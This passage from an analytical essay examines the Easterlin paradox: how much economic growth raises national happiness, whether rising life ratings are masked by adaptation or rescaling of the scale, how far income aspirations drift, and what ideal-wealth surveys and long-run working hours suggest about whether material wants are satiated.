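O'Connor writes that even on the largest estimate he and Easterlin obtained, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point, which makes growth sound almost useless for raising happiness.

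But an extra 1% a year also raises income slowly. After 100 years, people would be about 2.7 times as rich as without it, which is one unit of log income. The claim implies a slope of one point per unit of log income. The slope is only 0.4 when researchers compare individuals, and about 0.75 when they compare countries without adjusting for anything else. At a slope of 0.4, the same extra growth would take 250 years to add a point. If the 100-year figure were right, there would be no paradox, because growth would make countries happier faster than these comparisons predict.

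A one-point gain is also large for a whole country. In the Gallup data, the average rating is 6.7 in rich countries and 5.7 in upper-middle-income countries.

The 100-year figure comes from an estimate of b = 0.010 for the transition countries in the Gallup data. By Easterlin and O'Connor's own argument, these countries cannot provide a proper test. The estimates Easterlin and O'Connor prefer imply 1,000 and 500 years. Multiplying b by 100 converts any of their estimates into a slope on log income, because one percentage point of growth raises log income by about 0.01 a year.

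| Data and countries | b | Slope per unit of log income | Approximate 95% range for the slope | Years for an extra 1% growth to add one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values surveys, 54 countries, without the 13 | 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Values surveys, all 67 | 0.005 | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 200 |
| Gallup, 96 countries, without transition countries | 0.002 | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 500 |
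| Gallup, all 123 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.2 | 170 |
| Gallup, transition countries only | 0.010 | 1.0 | – | 100 |

One dispute is about whether the effect of growth on happiness is large enough to matter. Albinsky compares Easterlin and O'Connor's preferred estimates with the effect of giving cash to poor people. He calculates that a transfer that doubles a household's income raises its members' life satisfaction by about 0.14 points on average. On Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates, doubling a country's income raises life satisfaction by 0.07 or 0.17 points. So even those estimates are consistent with growth doing roughly as much good as cash, and growth reaches a whole population.

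Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute replied that an effect of this size is still tiny. If doubling income adds 0.1 points, a country needs ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold rise, to gain one point. This is a good reason to ask whether governments could do more for happiness in other ways. But the same reasoning applies to an individual's pay rise, so it doesn't show that growth is less effective than other increases in income.

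The other dispute is about how precise the estimates are. The 95% range for the 54 countries runs from −0.3 to 0.5, which includes both zero, the slope the paradox implies, and 0.4, the slope from comparing individuals. It excludes 0.75, the slope from comparing countries, but that figure comes from the life ladder, which tracks income more closely than life satisfaction does. The preferred Gallup estimate also uses the ladder, and its range includes all three slopes.

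The ranges are wide because any effect of growth would be small compared with everything else that changes a country's happiness. Across the 54 countries, the standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points for growth rates and about 0.033 points a year for happiness trends. If the true slope were 0.4, a country growing 1.7 percentage points faster than another would gain only an extra 0.007 points of happiness a year, and growth would explain about 4% of the variance in happiness trends. A test this precise would then find a significant relationship only about half the time, and the Gallup test only about a quarter of the time.

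In *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* (2022), Plant judged that Easterlin had the stronger case. He later concluded, after Albinsky's analysis and a point about the standard errors that he credits to the economist Caspar Kaiser, that there probably isn't enough data to know whether the paradox is true. That seems right, because Easterlin and O'Connor's test gives no good evidence that growth makes countries happier, but could easily have missed an effect as large as the one found among individuals.

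### Whether health and social support are channels

Oparina, Clark and Layard used the Gallup data to follow countries from year to year between 2009 and 2019, and related changes in the average ladder rating to changes in log income. In poor countries, happiness rose with income, and the slope was still 0.35 after they controlled for social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption. Results for middle-income countries were mixed. In rich countries, they found no significant relationship over time.

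Here too, the results lack significance largely because the estimates are imprecise. Without controls for personal or social conditions, the researchers' estimate over time for rich countries was 1.2, higher than for the poorest group, but its standard error was 0.8. When they compared rich countries with one another using all the controls, the 95% range for the slope was −0.35 to 0.98. They couldn't rule out that income matters as much in rich countries as in poor ones.

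O'Connor raises a different objection to this kind of analysis, that yearly data mostly capture short-run swings. Oparina and colleagues control for unemployment to try to remove the effect of the business cycle, and they acknowledge that they would have liked a longer period. Their data begin in the aftermath of a global recession and end just before the pandemic, so for many countries they cover mainly an expansion.

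The controls raise the same problem here as in comparisons between rich countries. Controlling for a variable removes part of income's estimated effect if income affects happiness through that variable, but the control is needed if the variable itself affects both income and happiness.

Some of the five controls are more likely than others to be channels. Healthy life expectancy depends partly on medicine, sanitation and food, which cost money. Freedom and honest government may do more to produce income than income does to produce them. It is hard to say whether income affects social support or the other way round. In an earlier (2024) version of the paper, the researchers concluded that in rich countries higher income "only matters due to its correlation with the social variables". By 2026 they had dropped this claim, and they now say the Gallup data cannot show whether the social conditions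 are channels or separate causes.

Even if the slope in rich countries were zero after these controls, it would mean only that more income adds nothing when health, freedom and social support stay the same. People in a rich country might get little from larger cars but a great deal from better cancer treatment. Their wants for some private goods would have satiated, but they would still have good reason to want a higher income.

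### When growth and happiness rise together

Some researchers now ask under what conditions growth goes with greater happiness. Mikucka, Sarracino and Dubrow, whose work O'Connor reviews, studied 46 countries between 1981 and 2012 and found that happiness was more likely to rise with growth where income inequality was stable or falling and where people's trust in one another did not decline. Oishi and Kesebir similarly found that growth did not improve happiness when inequality increased.

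Safety nets may matter too. In China in the 1990s, incomes rose sharply, but unemployment increased, the state withdrew many of its protections, and life satisfaction fell. Life satisfaction began to recover after the government adopted policies to improve employment and the safety net. Japan's economy grew quickly in the 1980s with little change in happiness. Happiness then rose in the 1990s and 2000s while growth was slow, an improvement that Sarracino, O'Connor and Ono attribute to an expansion of the safety net. A single country's history can't rule out other explanations, but these two cases show that happiness can stagnate or fall during fast growth and improve during slow growth.

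Easterlin and O'Connor also compared ten European countries between the early 1980s and the late 2010s. Of six possible explanations for the changes in life satisfaction, only the generosity of unemployment, sickness and pension benefits, and not economic growth, had a significant relationship with it. Welsch (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Explaining Happiness Trends in Europe by Welfare Policies and Economic Growth* and found that countries' starting levels of satisfaction alone accounted for 90% of the variation in how much it later changed. Satisfaction rose most in Spain, Italy and France, where it had been lowest, and fell in Denmark and Sweden, where it had been highest.

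A country that already averages above 8 out of 10 has little room to improve, so Welsch controlled for the starting level of satisfaction. Both growth and benefit generosity then predicted rising satisfaction, though each result was marginally significant. Growth raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.26 points more in the fastest-growing country than in the slowest, or about 0.7 points per unit of log income. The estimated effect of generosity fell to a third of its earlier size.

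Ten countries are very few for this kind of analysis. Part of the pattern may also be due to chance, because a country whose first survey result happened to be too low would appear to become more satisfied afterwards even if nothing had changed. But the original finding that generosity mattered and growth didn't came from the same ten countries, so it is no more secure.

Albinsky applied Easterlin and O'Connor's method to other things that might affect how happy countries are. In the Gallup data, falling ill-health had almost no relationship with happiness trends, and rising pollution was associated with slightly greater happiness. He puts little weight on these results, but they suggest that the method is poor at detecting causes of happiness, even those that hardly anyone doubts.

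### Why a flat trend would not mean satisfied wants

Even if better data showed that growth leaves average happiness unchanged, it would not follow that people already had what they wanted. The trend in happiness has been flat or falling in India and Nigeria as well as in rich countries. Many Nigerians lacked clean water and basic medicine in 1990, so the later fall in life satisfaction there does not show that they had wanted nothing more.

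The ratings in rich countries don't suggest contentment either. On average, people there place themselves more than three steps below the top of the ladder, which represents the best possible life.

Average happiness can also stay flat because something else cancels the gains from higher income. If a pay rise makes a Chinese worker happier, and losing her job security makes her less happy by the same amount, her happiness rating stays the same, even though she would be less happy without the extra money.

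Easterlin's own explanation points even further away from satiation. He argued that people judge their incomes mainly by comparison with what others have, so when everyone gets richer, everyone's standard for a good income rises. If a woman's income and her idea of a decent income both doubled, she would rate her life the same as before but want twice as much.

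## Rising expectations or stricter ratings

If a woman's income doubles from $40,000 to $80,000 and her standards rise with it, she could rate her life the same as before for either of two reasons. She may be no more satisfied, because her higher standards cancelled the gain. Or she may be more satisfied but rate her life more strictly, like a teacher who moves to a better school and starts giving a 7 to work that would once have earned an 8.

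The first process is hedonic adaptation, also known as the hedonic treadmill, in which people get used to better conditions and the gain in happiness fades. Comparison with others, which Easterlin stressed, can have the same effect. The second process is rescaling, a change over time in what people mean by the numbers on a happiness scale. If rescaling explains why ratings stayed flat, growth may still have made people happier.

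Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, write the two accounts as functions:

adaptation: rating = f(h(c, a))

rescaling: rating = f(h(c), a)

Here c is a person's conditions, such as her income, and a is the standard she has come to expect. The function h gives her actual satisfaction, and the reporting function f turns that satisfaction into a number. In the first line, her standard is part of h, so her utility function shifts over time and the same income feels different. In the second, her standard affects only f, so she gives the same feeling a different number.

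Suppose that each doubling of income adds 1.4 points to her satisfaction as long as her standards stay where they are. (The real effect is several times smaller, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) If she adapts, her satisfaction is

h = 7 + 1.4 × log₂(c / a)

It rises to 8.4 just after her income doubles, then falls back to 7 as her standard catches up. If she rescales instead, her satisfaction stays at 8.4, and she reports

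rating = (h − k) / d

where k is the satisfaction she would get from the worst life she can imagine, and d is the length of her scale compared with the old one. Her scale may stretch, because she can now imagine a much better life but no better worst one. With d = 1.2 and k = 0, she reports 8.4 / 1.2 = 7. Or both ends may shift up by 1.4 points, and she reports 8.4 − 1.4 = 7.

| | Before | After adaptation | After a stretch | After a shift |
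|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Actual satisfaction, on the old scale | 7 | 7 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Worst and best lives, on the old scale | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 12 | 1.4 and 11.4 |
| Her answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An interviewer sees only the last row. Even if the respondent has adapted completely, she has good reason to keep the extra money, because going back to $40,000 while her standard is still $80,000 would take her down to 5.6.

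### How far aspirations rise with income

The Dutch economist Bernard van Praag began to measure such standards around 1970 by asking people which incomes they would call "very bad", "sufficient", "good" and so on in their own circumstances. Van Praag (1988), in *The Relativity of the Welfare Concept*, reports that people with 10% higher incomes give answers about 6% higher, an effect he calls preference drift. The drift here is about 0.6, on a scale where 0 means that everyone agrees on what a good income is and 1 means that standards keep pace with income, so a raise brings no lasting gain.

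Van Praag (2004), in *The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction*, estimates the drift in standards at 0.5 to 0.6 and could not confirm Easterlin's view that adaptation is complete. He models satisfaction as a curve that rises with income from 0 to 1. With a drift of 0.6 and the average steepness he found in a 1997 German sample, someone at 0.50 expects a doubling of her income to take her to 0.94, but she is at 0.73 once her standards have risen. Van Praag equates the satisfaction she expects with decision utility, because people base their choices on it, and the satisfaction she ends up with with experienced utility.

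*The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness* (Stutzer, 2003) tested whether people with higher standards are less satisfied. Between 1992 and 1994, about 4,500 residents of Switzerland told interviewers what income they would consider sufficient for their household and rated their lives from 1 to 10. Among people with the same income, those who named a figure twice as high rated their lives 0.27 points lower. Among people who named the same figure, those with twice the income rated their lives higher by a similar amount. Stutzer could not reject the hypothesis that only the gap between income and aspiration matters.

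In this survey, people with 10% higher incomes had 4.2% higher aspirations. Where average income in the community was 10% higher, people's aspirations were 1.9% higher. This effect was 2.3% for people who had contact with their neighbours and 1.2% in general, which suggests that comparison plays a part, even if more expensive housing explains some of the effect.

If everyone's income rose by 10%, aspirations would rise by about 4.2% because people were richer and 1.9% because their neighbours were, or about 6% in all. That is less than the 10% rise a full treadmill would require. Comparisons with people further away might account for the rest, but on these estimates a good part of the gain from growth should remain.

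Most of this evidence compares different people at one moment. Aspirations may raise income, because people with expensive tastes may work harder to earn more. Unhappy people may also overstate the income they need. When Stutzer left out the 137 least satisfied people, the effect of aspirations shrank somewhat but remained significant.

Studies that follow people over time give mixed results. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty years of German data and could not reject complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off, but they found little sign that men adapt to unemployment. The economist Caspar Kaiser found no significant adaptation to income in two of the most widely used surveys, one German and one British.

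Neither the aspiration studies nor these follow-ups can rule out rescaling. A widow whose rating recovers may feel as well as she did, or she may have stopped comparing her life with the one she lost. Someone who now calls $80,000 "sufficient" may be harder to please or just use the word more strictly. Van Praag admitted that he could not tell whether two people who call the same income good are equally satisfied with it.

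### Rebuilding fifty years of American happiness

Prati and Senik look for rescaling by comparing people's memories of where they stood in the past with the ratings given at the time. In 1959 the pollster Hadley Cantril, who devised the life ladder, asked Americans where they stood on it and where they had stood five years earlier. Gallup later repeated both questions. Prati and Senik assembled 19 surveys up to 2008, some from newly digitised archives.

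On average, people placed themselves 0.74 steps above where they said they had stood five years before. If they had really kept improving at that rate, the ratings should have risen several steps over half a century. Instead, the ratings showed no clear trend, apart from jumps when the data source changed.

The calculation for the first five years shows how the method works:

1. In 1959, the average rating was 6.58.
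2. In 1964, people remembered their position five years earlier as 5.92. Prati and Senik add 0.12 for faulty memory, which makes 6.04.
3. They assume that the remaining difference comes from the scale. If it stretched, it became 6.58 / 6.04 = 1.09 times as long. If it shifted, it moved up by 6.58 − 6.04 = 0.54 points.
4. The average rating in 1964 was 6.81. On the 1959 scale, that is about 7.4 with either correction.

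Repeating this for each five-year period gives a steeply rising series. If the scale only stretched, it was 2.4 times as long by 2008, and the average American stood at 17.2 on the 1959 scale. If the scale only shifted, it moved up by about 5.6 points, and satisfaction roughly doubled. American GDP per person almost tripled over the same years.

The standard errors that Prati and Senik report imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 2.3 points in 1959 and 1.9 in 2008. If the scale stretched to 2.4 times its old length, 1.9 points in 2008 would equal about 4.6 of the 1959 points. Actual satisfaction, measured in 1959 points, would then have to be about twice as unequal as it was in 1959, which is a large increase to accept on the basis of this calculation. Shifting the whole scale would leave the spread of answers unchanged, but Prati and Senik think it less plausible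 that the scale only shifted.

In an online survey of 1,627 Americans, 42% said their idea of the best possible life had risen over the past five years, 20% said it had fallen, and 38% said it was about the same. These answers are evidence of some rescaling, but people whose standards had risen through adaptation might answer the same way.

### Whether memory can bear the weight

People may misremember how happy they were, and even a small error matters because it is added nine times, once for each five-year interval. If people remembered themselves as about 0.74 of a step less satisfied than they had been at every interval, that alone would produce the whole upward shift, so the result depends on the true error being smaller than that. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6, and satisfaction still rose.

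The researchers estimated the error in people's recall by asking Americans to rate their lives and then, two weeks later, to recall where they had stood. The recalled ratings averaged 0.12 points lower than the originals. The researchers attributed this gap to memory, since the scale can hardly have changed in two weeks, and assumed the error would be no larger after five years. To support that assumption, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their past income bracket, and found the same average error after two years as after one.

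Asking people to recall their income bracket tests their memory for a fact, but Easterlin's explanation concerns feelings. He argued that people asked about their past happiness do not recall it at all. They think of what they had then and judge it by what they expect now. Someone who remembers living in a small flat without a car concludes that she must have been less happy then, even if she was content. The two-week test would miss this mistake because people's circumstances two weeks ago were nearly the same as today's. The size of the error also varies between places, and in a South African sample it was about 0.45 points after only two weeks.

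However, the memory errors would have to work in both directions, because a general habit of thinking that life gets better could not make the rebuilt series fall, as it does in Ukraine and France. When Gallup interviewed Ukrainians in 2023, during the Russian invasion, they rated their lives about the same as Ukrainians had in 2018 but remembered 2018 as much better, so the rebuilt series falls by about two steps. In France, people rated 2020, the year of the lockdowns, as one of the happiest on record, but they remembered 2019 as better than people had rated it at the time, so the rebuilt series falls there too.

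Easterlin's account could explain this, since people would judge the peacetime past by wartime standards and find it excellent. But it would also mean that Ukrainians under invasion were really as satisfied as before, which is hard to believe. Life ratings also held steady during the pandemic, even though depression and anxiety disorders rose by about a quarter worldwide. Rescaling therefore seems to be a large part of the explanation for sudden disasters, but that doesn't show it matters as much over fifty years of slow improvement.

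Prati and Senik also show that their corrected measure fits people's accounts of their lives better than ordinary ratings do. Among 990 people in Britain, the yearly change in ordinary ratings correlated at 0.34 with how much better or worse people said they felt than a year before, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for the corrected measure. But people gave the remembered rating and the comparison in the same interview, so a memory error that affected both would also raise the correlation.

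More impressively, changes in the corrected measure were better than changes in ordinary ratings at predicting who would marry or have a child the following year. But even this may be partly because the two answers come from the same interview, so subtracting one from the other cancels out the passing mood that affected both.

Prati and Senik call the two accounts "observationally equivalent." They do not claim to have shown that rescaling is the right one, and they do not try to measure the share of each. The ordinary series is right if there is no rescaling, and the rebuilt one is right if there is no adaptation. They consider both assumptions implausibly extreme and expect the truth to lie between them, so the 17.2 is best read as an upper limit.

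### Life events as a measuring rod

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, looks for rescaling without relying on memory. If losing a job hurts as much today as it did in 1991, but each point on the scale now covers a larger change in well-being, people will report a smaller drop.

Harrison used about 650,000 observations from a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1991 to 2022. He estimated how much ratings changed in the year of five events: becoming unemployed, separating, losing a partner to death, starting a relationship and moving in together. He then averaged these effects, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The average effect fell by about 35% over the period. If the events still matter as much as they did, each point on the scale now represents about 1.5 times as much as it used to (1 / 0.65), and today's average rating of about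 7.4 would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

That is a stretch of about 1.5% a year. Prati and Senik's figures work out at a little under 2% a year for the United States, and they report 1.9% for France between 2016 and 2023. The two methods have different weaknesses but give similar answers, which counts in favour of rescaling.

The individual events are less persuasive. A longer scale should shrink every effect in the same proportion, but only three of the five faded:

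| Event | Change in its effect on ratings, 1991–2022 |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | clear fall, from roughly −0.6 to −0.3 points |
| Moving in together | clear fall |
| New relationship | smaller fall, uncertain |
| Separation | no clear change |
| Death of a partner | no clear change; about 20% larger at the end |

Chance could explain the exceptions, since the range for the death of a partner runs from an effect 37% smaller than at the start to one 72% larger. But because the estimates are so imprecise, the data also give little support to the claim that all the effects shrank together. The two happy events make up more than half of the average, and moving in with someone may be a smaller step than it was in 1991.

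Harrison tried to rule out such changes by adjusting for people's ages and how common each event was. The average also fell when he counted only the first time each event happened to a person. When he excluded people who had already been through the event, the fall was only about 20%. He concedes he can't rule out every social change that might have softened the effects of these events, such as wider access to counselling.

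The usual explanation for why scales stretch is that people rate more strictly as they grow richer. If so, controlling for their income should remove much of the decline. It didn't, and neither did controlling for the incomes of people they might compare themselves with. Harrison suggests that social media or generational change may have raised standards instead, which is possible but untested.

Life events also cannot reveal a shift in the scale, because a shift changes all ratings by the same amount and leaves the measured effect of each event unchanged. If Germans' idea of the worst possible life had become about four points worse, their scale could have stretched without any gain in happiness. Harrison therefore treats a 50% understatement as a plausible upper bound on the effect of stretching.

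Both methods also assume that people space the numbers evenly. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025) finds that people depart from even spacing only mildly. It also re-estimates more than 30,000 results from economics papers and finds that even modest departures make comparisons of effect sizes unreliable, though they rarely turn a positive effect into a negative one. The 35% fall is such a comparison, but Harrison replies that uneven spacing would make effects shrink over time only if the spacing had changed or people had become happier.

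### What could separate the two accounts

Prati and Senik recommend that surveys ask people every year how satisfied they were a year ago and, at least once, how satisfied they were two weeks ago. Researchers could then estimate the memory error separately for each country and follow individuals. But these questions would not separate rescaling from Easterlin's kind of adaptation, since in both cases people would rate a poorer past lower than they did at the time.

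Reports of passing feelings offer a better test, because someone asked whether she felt anxious yesterday has less need to imagine the best possible life. If growth had improved people's moods while their life ratings stayed flat, that would favour rescaling. As evidence against rescaling, Harrison cites Kahneman and Krueger, who found that people's circumstances had similar effects on their moods and their life satisfaction, and inferred that rescaling was slight. But they compared people at one time, which would not reveal a scale that everyone had stretched equally.

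Researchers can also look at what people do. If a rating of 5 means a better life than it used to, people who give a 5 should now be less likely to leave their jobs or partners. Harrison used this link between ratings and actions in an earlier post, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, and reached the opposite conclusion from his later paper. Commenters objected that the link between real happiness and these actions may also change, for instance if divorce becomes easier. The same objection applies to the later paper's assumption that life events matter as much as they used to.

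The most direct check is to ask people in different years to rate the same description of a stranger's life. If the ratings fall, people are marking more strictly. Studies of this kind have usually found modest rescaling, according to Harrison. The description has to say how the stranger feels as well as what she owns, or people might rate her lower because they think they would be miserable with so little. Few long-running surveys have included such descriptions, so researchers can't apply the test to the decades in dispute.

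## How much people say they want and how much they work for more

Happiness ratings don't measure whether people want more, but researchers can ask them directly. For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, the psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people in 42 samples from 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and say how much money they wanted in it.

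People answered by choosing a prize in a hypothetical lottery where every prize had the same odds. The eight prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) used a lottery because people asked about large sums might otherwise think of the long hours, risky investments or crimes it would take to get them.

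Bain and Bongiorno reasoned that anyone with unlimited wants would pick the $100 billion. In every country only a minority did, from 8% to 39%. In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. (No whole number of countries out of 33 comes to 86%, but 36 of the 42 samples does, so the figure probably counts samples.)

Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* reports that 32% of Americans and 8% of Chinese chose the top prize in one of the researchers' two surveys, as did 39% of Indonesians and 8% of Russians in the other. The top prize was more popular among younger people, city-dwellers and people who valued power, success and independence. It was also more popular in countries where people accept inequality and give more weight to the group, though China is an exception to both patterns. A country's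 level of economic development made no difference.

### What it means to choose $10 million

Quartz reports that, by the study's calculation, $1 million gives a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78 only $25,000 a year. Ten million would give her $250,000 a year even without interest, about six times what the average American consumes today. Average consumption would take 93 years to reach that level at 2% annual growth, or 19 years at the 10% in Jones's model of AI-driven growth.

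If we take these answers at face value, most people want an amount that a fast-growing economy could supply within their lifetimes. But hardly anyone who chose $10 million can know what living on it is like. Someone with an income of $75,000 a year, which is more than almost anyone in the worldwide Gallup data had, would need 133 years to save $10 million even if she spent nothing.

Turning down free money is also strange. Even a person with η = 3, for whom extra money soon loses almost all its value, would take the $100 billion. A person whose wants had completely satiated would be indifferent, and she could still take the largest prize and give most of it away. Someone who prefers $10 million must either think a larger fortune would make her life worse, perhaps by attracting kidnappers or relatives asking for money, or be answering a different question. I suspect most people said how much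 would be enough for the life they had pictured, which is a natural way to read the question. If so, their answers are good evidence of what they say they want, but poor evidence that they would refuse a larger sum.

Choosing the top prize is just as ambiguous, because someone who wants $100 billion to eradicate malaria may want very little for themselves. Bain reports that people who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they did not rank helping others higher among their values.

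The wish for $10 million might also grow once people had it, like the standards that van Praag measured. Suppose that a woman on $40,000 a year thinks $250,000 would be enough, and that her idea of enough drifts upward with her income:

enough = $250,000 × (income / $40,000)^d

With a drift (d) of 0.6, the upper end of van Praag's estimates, she wants about $750,000 by the time she has $250,000. But her standard rises more slowly than her income, so her income eventually catches up.

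| Drift (d) | Income at which she has enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | $250,000 |
| 0.4 | $850,000 |
| 0.6 | $3.9 million |
| 0.8 | $380 million |
| 1 | never |

Van Praag asked people about good incomes, not ideal ones, and nobody has measured the drift at incomes near these. The table mainly shows that we can tell little from a stated amount about where wants would stop unless we also know how quickly standards rise.

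Some of Bain and Bongiorno's results count against a large drift. If richer people had higher standards, they should have chosen larger prizes. Bain found no meaningful difference by socioeconomic status, but the prizes were too far apart for this to settle the question. With a drift of 0.6, someone with twice the income would want 1.5 times as much money, which is less than a fifth of the way from one prize to the next on a logarithmic scale. The lack of any difference between rich and poor countries is stronger evidence, because incomes there can differ tenfold or more. At the same drift, that would move the average answer by more than half the distance between prizes.

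### Whether new wants replace old ones

In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain writes that after the study appeared, economists pointed him to older evidence that wants do keep growing. Richard Easterlin had used American surveys from the 1970s to the 1990s in which interviewers handed people a card with 24 items. They asked which items people personally considered part of "the good life", and then which they already had. Ten of the items were consumer goods, including a home, a car, a second colour television, really nice clothes, a swimming pool and a vacation home.

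Easterlin compared answers from 1978 with answers given in 1994 by people born in the same years, who were then 16 years older.

| Age in 1978 | Goods owned, 1978 → 1994 | Goods wanted, 1978 → 1994 | Wanted minus owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 1.7 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 5.6 | 2.7 → 2.5 |
| 30–44 | 2.5 → 3.2 | 4.3 → 5.4 | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| 45–59 | 3.0 → 3.2 | 4.4 → 5.0 | 1.4 → 1.8 |

As people acquired more goods, the number they wanted rose by about as much, so they still had about two fewer than they wanted. In the youngest group, the share who wanted a vacation home rose from 26% to 47% as more of them got homes and cars, though only 3% had a vacation home by 1994. Easterlin concluded that new wants replace satisfied ones.

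Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the surveys using all 11,865 respondents. They object that Easterlin picked particular ages and years without a clear reason, sometimes used education instead of reported income, and treated some statistically insignificant results as findings. In the full data, about a third of respondents had everything they wanted from the list, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

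The first result refutes the claim that everyone always wants more goods of this kind. Easterlin's theory predicts the second. He argued that young adults start out wanting much the same things whatever their prospects, and that those who go on to earn more can buy more of them, so at any one time richer people should be closer to having what they want. Comparing richer with poorer people cannot test his claim that a person's wants grow as her own income grows. His own test also has a weakness. The people interviewed in 1994 were not the ones interviewed earlier, and Americans of every age may have come to want more over those years for reasons unrelated to their own incomes.

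A list of ten goods can also make people look satisfied when they aren't. Someone who owns a one-bedroom flat has "a home you own", even if she wants a house by the sea. She might also want a boat, which wasn't on the list. Bain says reviewers called this a fundamental flaw in his work, though nobody had held it against Easterlin's. His complaint about the double standard is fair, but the limitation affects both studies.

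To get around this problem, Bain and Bongiorno looked at two broader items on the card, "a lot of money" and a job that pays much more than average. Only about half of people counted either as part of the good life. Few of the others can have been rich already, because no more than 7% of any group in Easterlin's tables said they had a lot of money. These answers are better evidence of modest wants than the list of goods, since money can buy things that weren't on the card. But the share who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain links the rise to cuts to public services under Reagan. That is possible, but we would also expect a rise if wants grew with the economy.

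Bain also quotes a journal editor, an economics professor, who rejected the paper partly because the number of economists who believe in "literal non-satiation" is "very, very small". Bain takes this as an admission that textbooks lie to students. Both have a point, since the theory doesn't need anyone to want endless goods, but several textbooks do tell students that human wants are unlimited.

### Two centuries of shorter hours

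People can say that $10 million would be enough without giving anything up, but working less usually means giving up income. If their material wants were running out, we would expect them to take more of the gains from economic growth as free time.

Working hours have fallen to some extent as productivity has risen. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the average worker worldwide worked about 3,200 hours a year in 1800 and works about 2,100 today. That is still 40 hours a week, compared with the 15 that Keynes forecast for 2030. Output per hour rose about 24-fold over the same period, and the paper estimates that hours fall by 0.15% for every 1% rise in productivity.

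They also write that people used 35 to 40% of the rise in productivity to reduce their hours. This means that people produce 35 to 40% less than they would if they still worked as long as in 1800, not that more than a third of each year's growth went into leisure. At an elasticity of −0.15, a 1% rise in productivity brings 0.15% fewer hours and 0.85% more output. If that elasticity held, cutting the week from 40 hours to 15 would take a 700-fold rise in productivity, or about 330 years of growth at 2% a year.

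Economists explain the slow decline in working hours by two opposing effects of higher pay. The substitution effect encourages people to work more, because each hour off costs more in lost wages. The income effect encourages them to work less, because they can afford more free time. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2020) finds that hours have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year across countries and over time. It shows that a stable utility function can account for this decline if the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect.

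Which effect wins depends on η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value. Suppose a worker earns w an hour, works h hours and spends everything she earns. She will stop working when the goods she could buy with another hour's pay are worth no more to her than the burden of working it:

w × (wh)^(−η) = burden of the last hour

With log utility (η = 1), the left side is 1/h. The wage drops out, so she works the same hours however much her pay rises. If η is above 1, she works less as her wage rises. If the burden of the last hour grows by k% when she works 1% longer, the elasticity of her hours with respect to her wage is

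−(η − 1) / (η + k)

A value of −0.15 requires η to be about 1.35 if k is 1, and about 1.5 if k is 2. With either value of η, the utility people get from consumption would have an upper limit.

That inference depends on the assumption that people chose their own hours. Andreescu and colleagues call their estimate a "political" elasticity. Most of the fall in hours happened between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were winning limits on working time. Workers may well have supported those campaigns because they wanted more leisure and could not get it individually, since few employers let one person go home early. In that case, the size of the fall depends on workers' bargaining power as well as on their wants.

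Comparisons between countries also suggest that income matters less than institutions for how much people work. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, compiled surveys covering 97% of the world's population and found that income explains only a small part of the differences in working time. Their averages per adult, including people without jobs, are 23 hours a week in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones (NBER, *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time*, 2025). Teenagers and older people work less in richer countries, but income no longer predicts their hours once Gethin and Saez account for schooling and pensions.

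Americans aged 20 to 59 averaged about 30 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and average about the same now. Men now work fewer paid hours, and women work more because more of them have jobs. Part of the increase for women replaced unpaid work at home, which these figures leave out, so total work may have fallen. Still, paid hours have stayed about the same over a century of rapid economic growth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans are running out of things to buy.

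Weekly working hours don't reflect the free time people now have in retirement. Crafts (2021) calculates in *The 15-Hour Week* that the hours of leisure and home production a person in Britain could expect over a lifetime rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, somewhat more than Keynes would have expected. Most of the increase came from living longer and spending many more years retired. Saving for retirement is one reason people still work more than 15 hours a week.

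Workers who would like shorter hours don't seem to want a week close to the 15 hours Keynes predicted. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) uses a model of labour supply and evidence on the hours Germans work and want to work to estimate that the best length for the German working week is 37 hours.

### What people do with a windfall

A lottery prize makes a person richer without changing what an hour of work pays, so it isolates the income effect. It can also test whether people already have enough. A woman who works only for the money and already consumes all she wants would respond to an extra $10,000 a year by earning $10,000 less, ignoring tax, and spending the same as before. The more of the prize a winner spends on herself, the further she was from having enough.

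Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that Swedish lottery winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize. At that rate, someone who won $230,000 would earn about $2,300 less a year. The drop came soon after the win and lasted.

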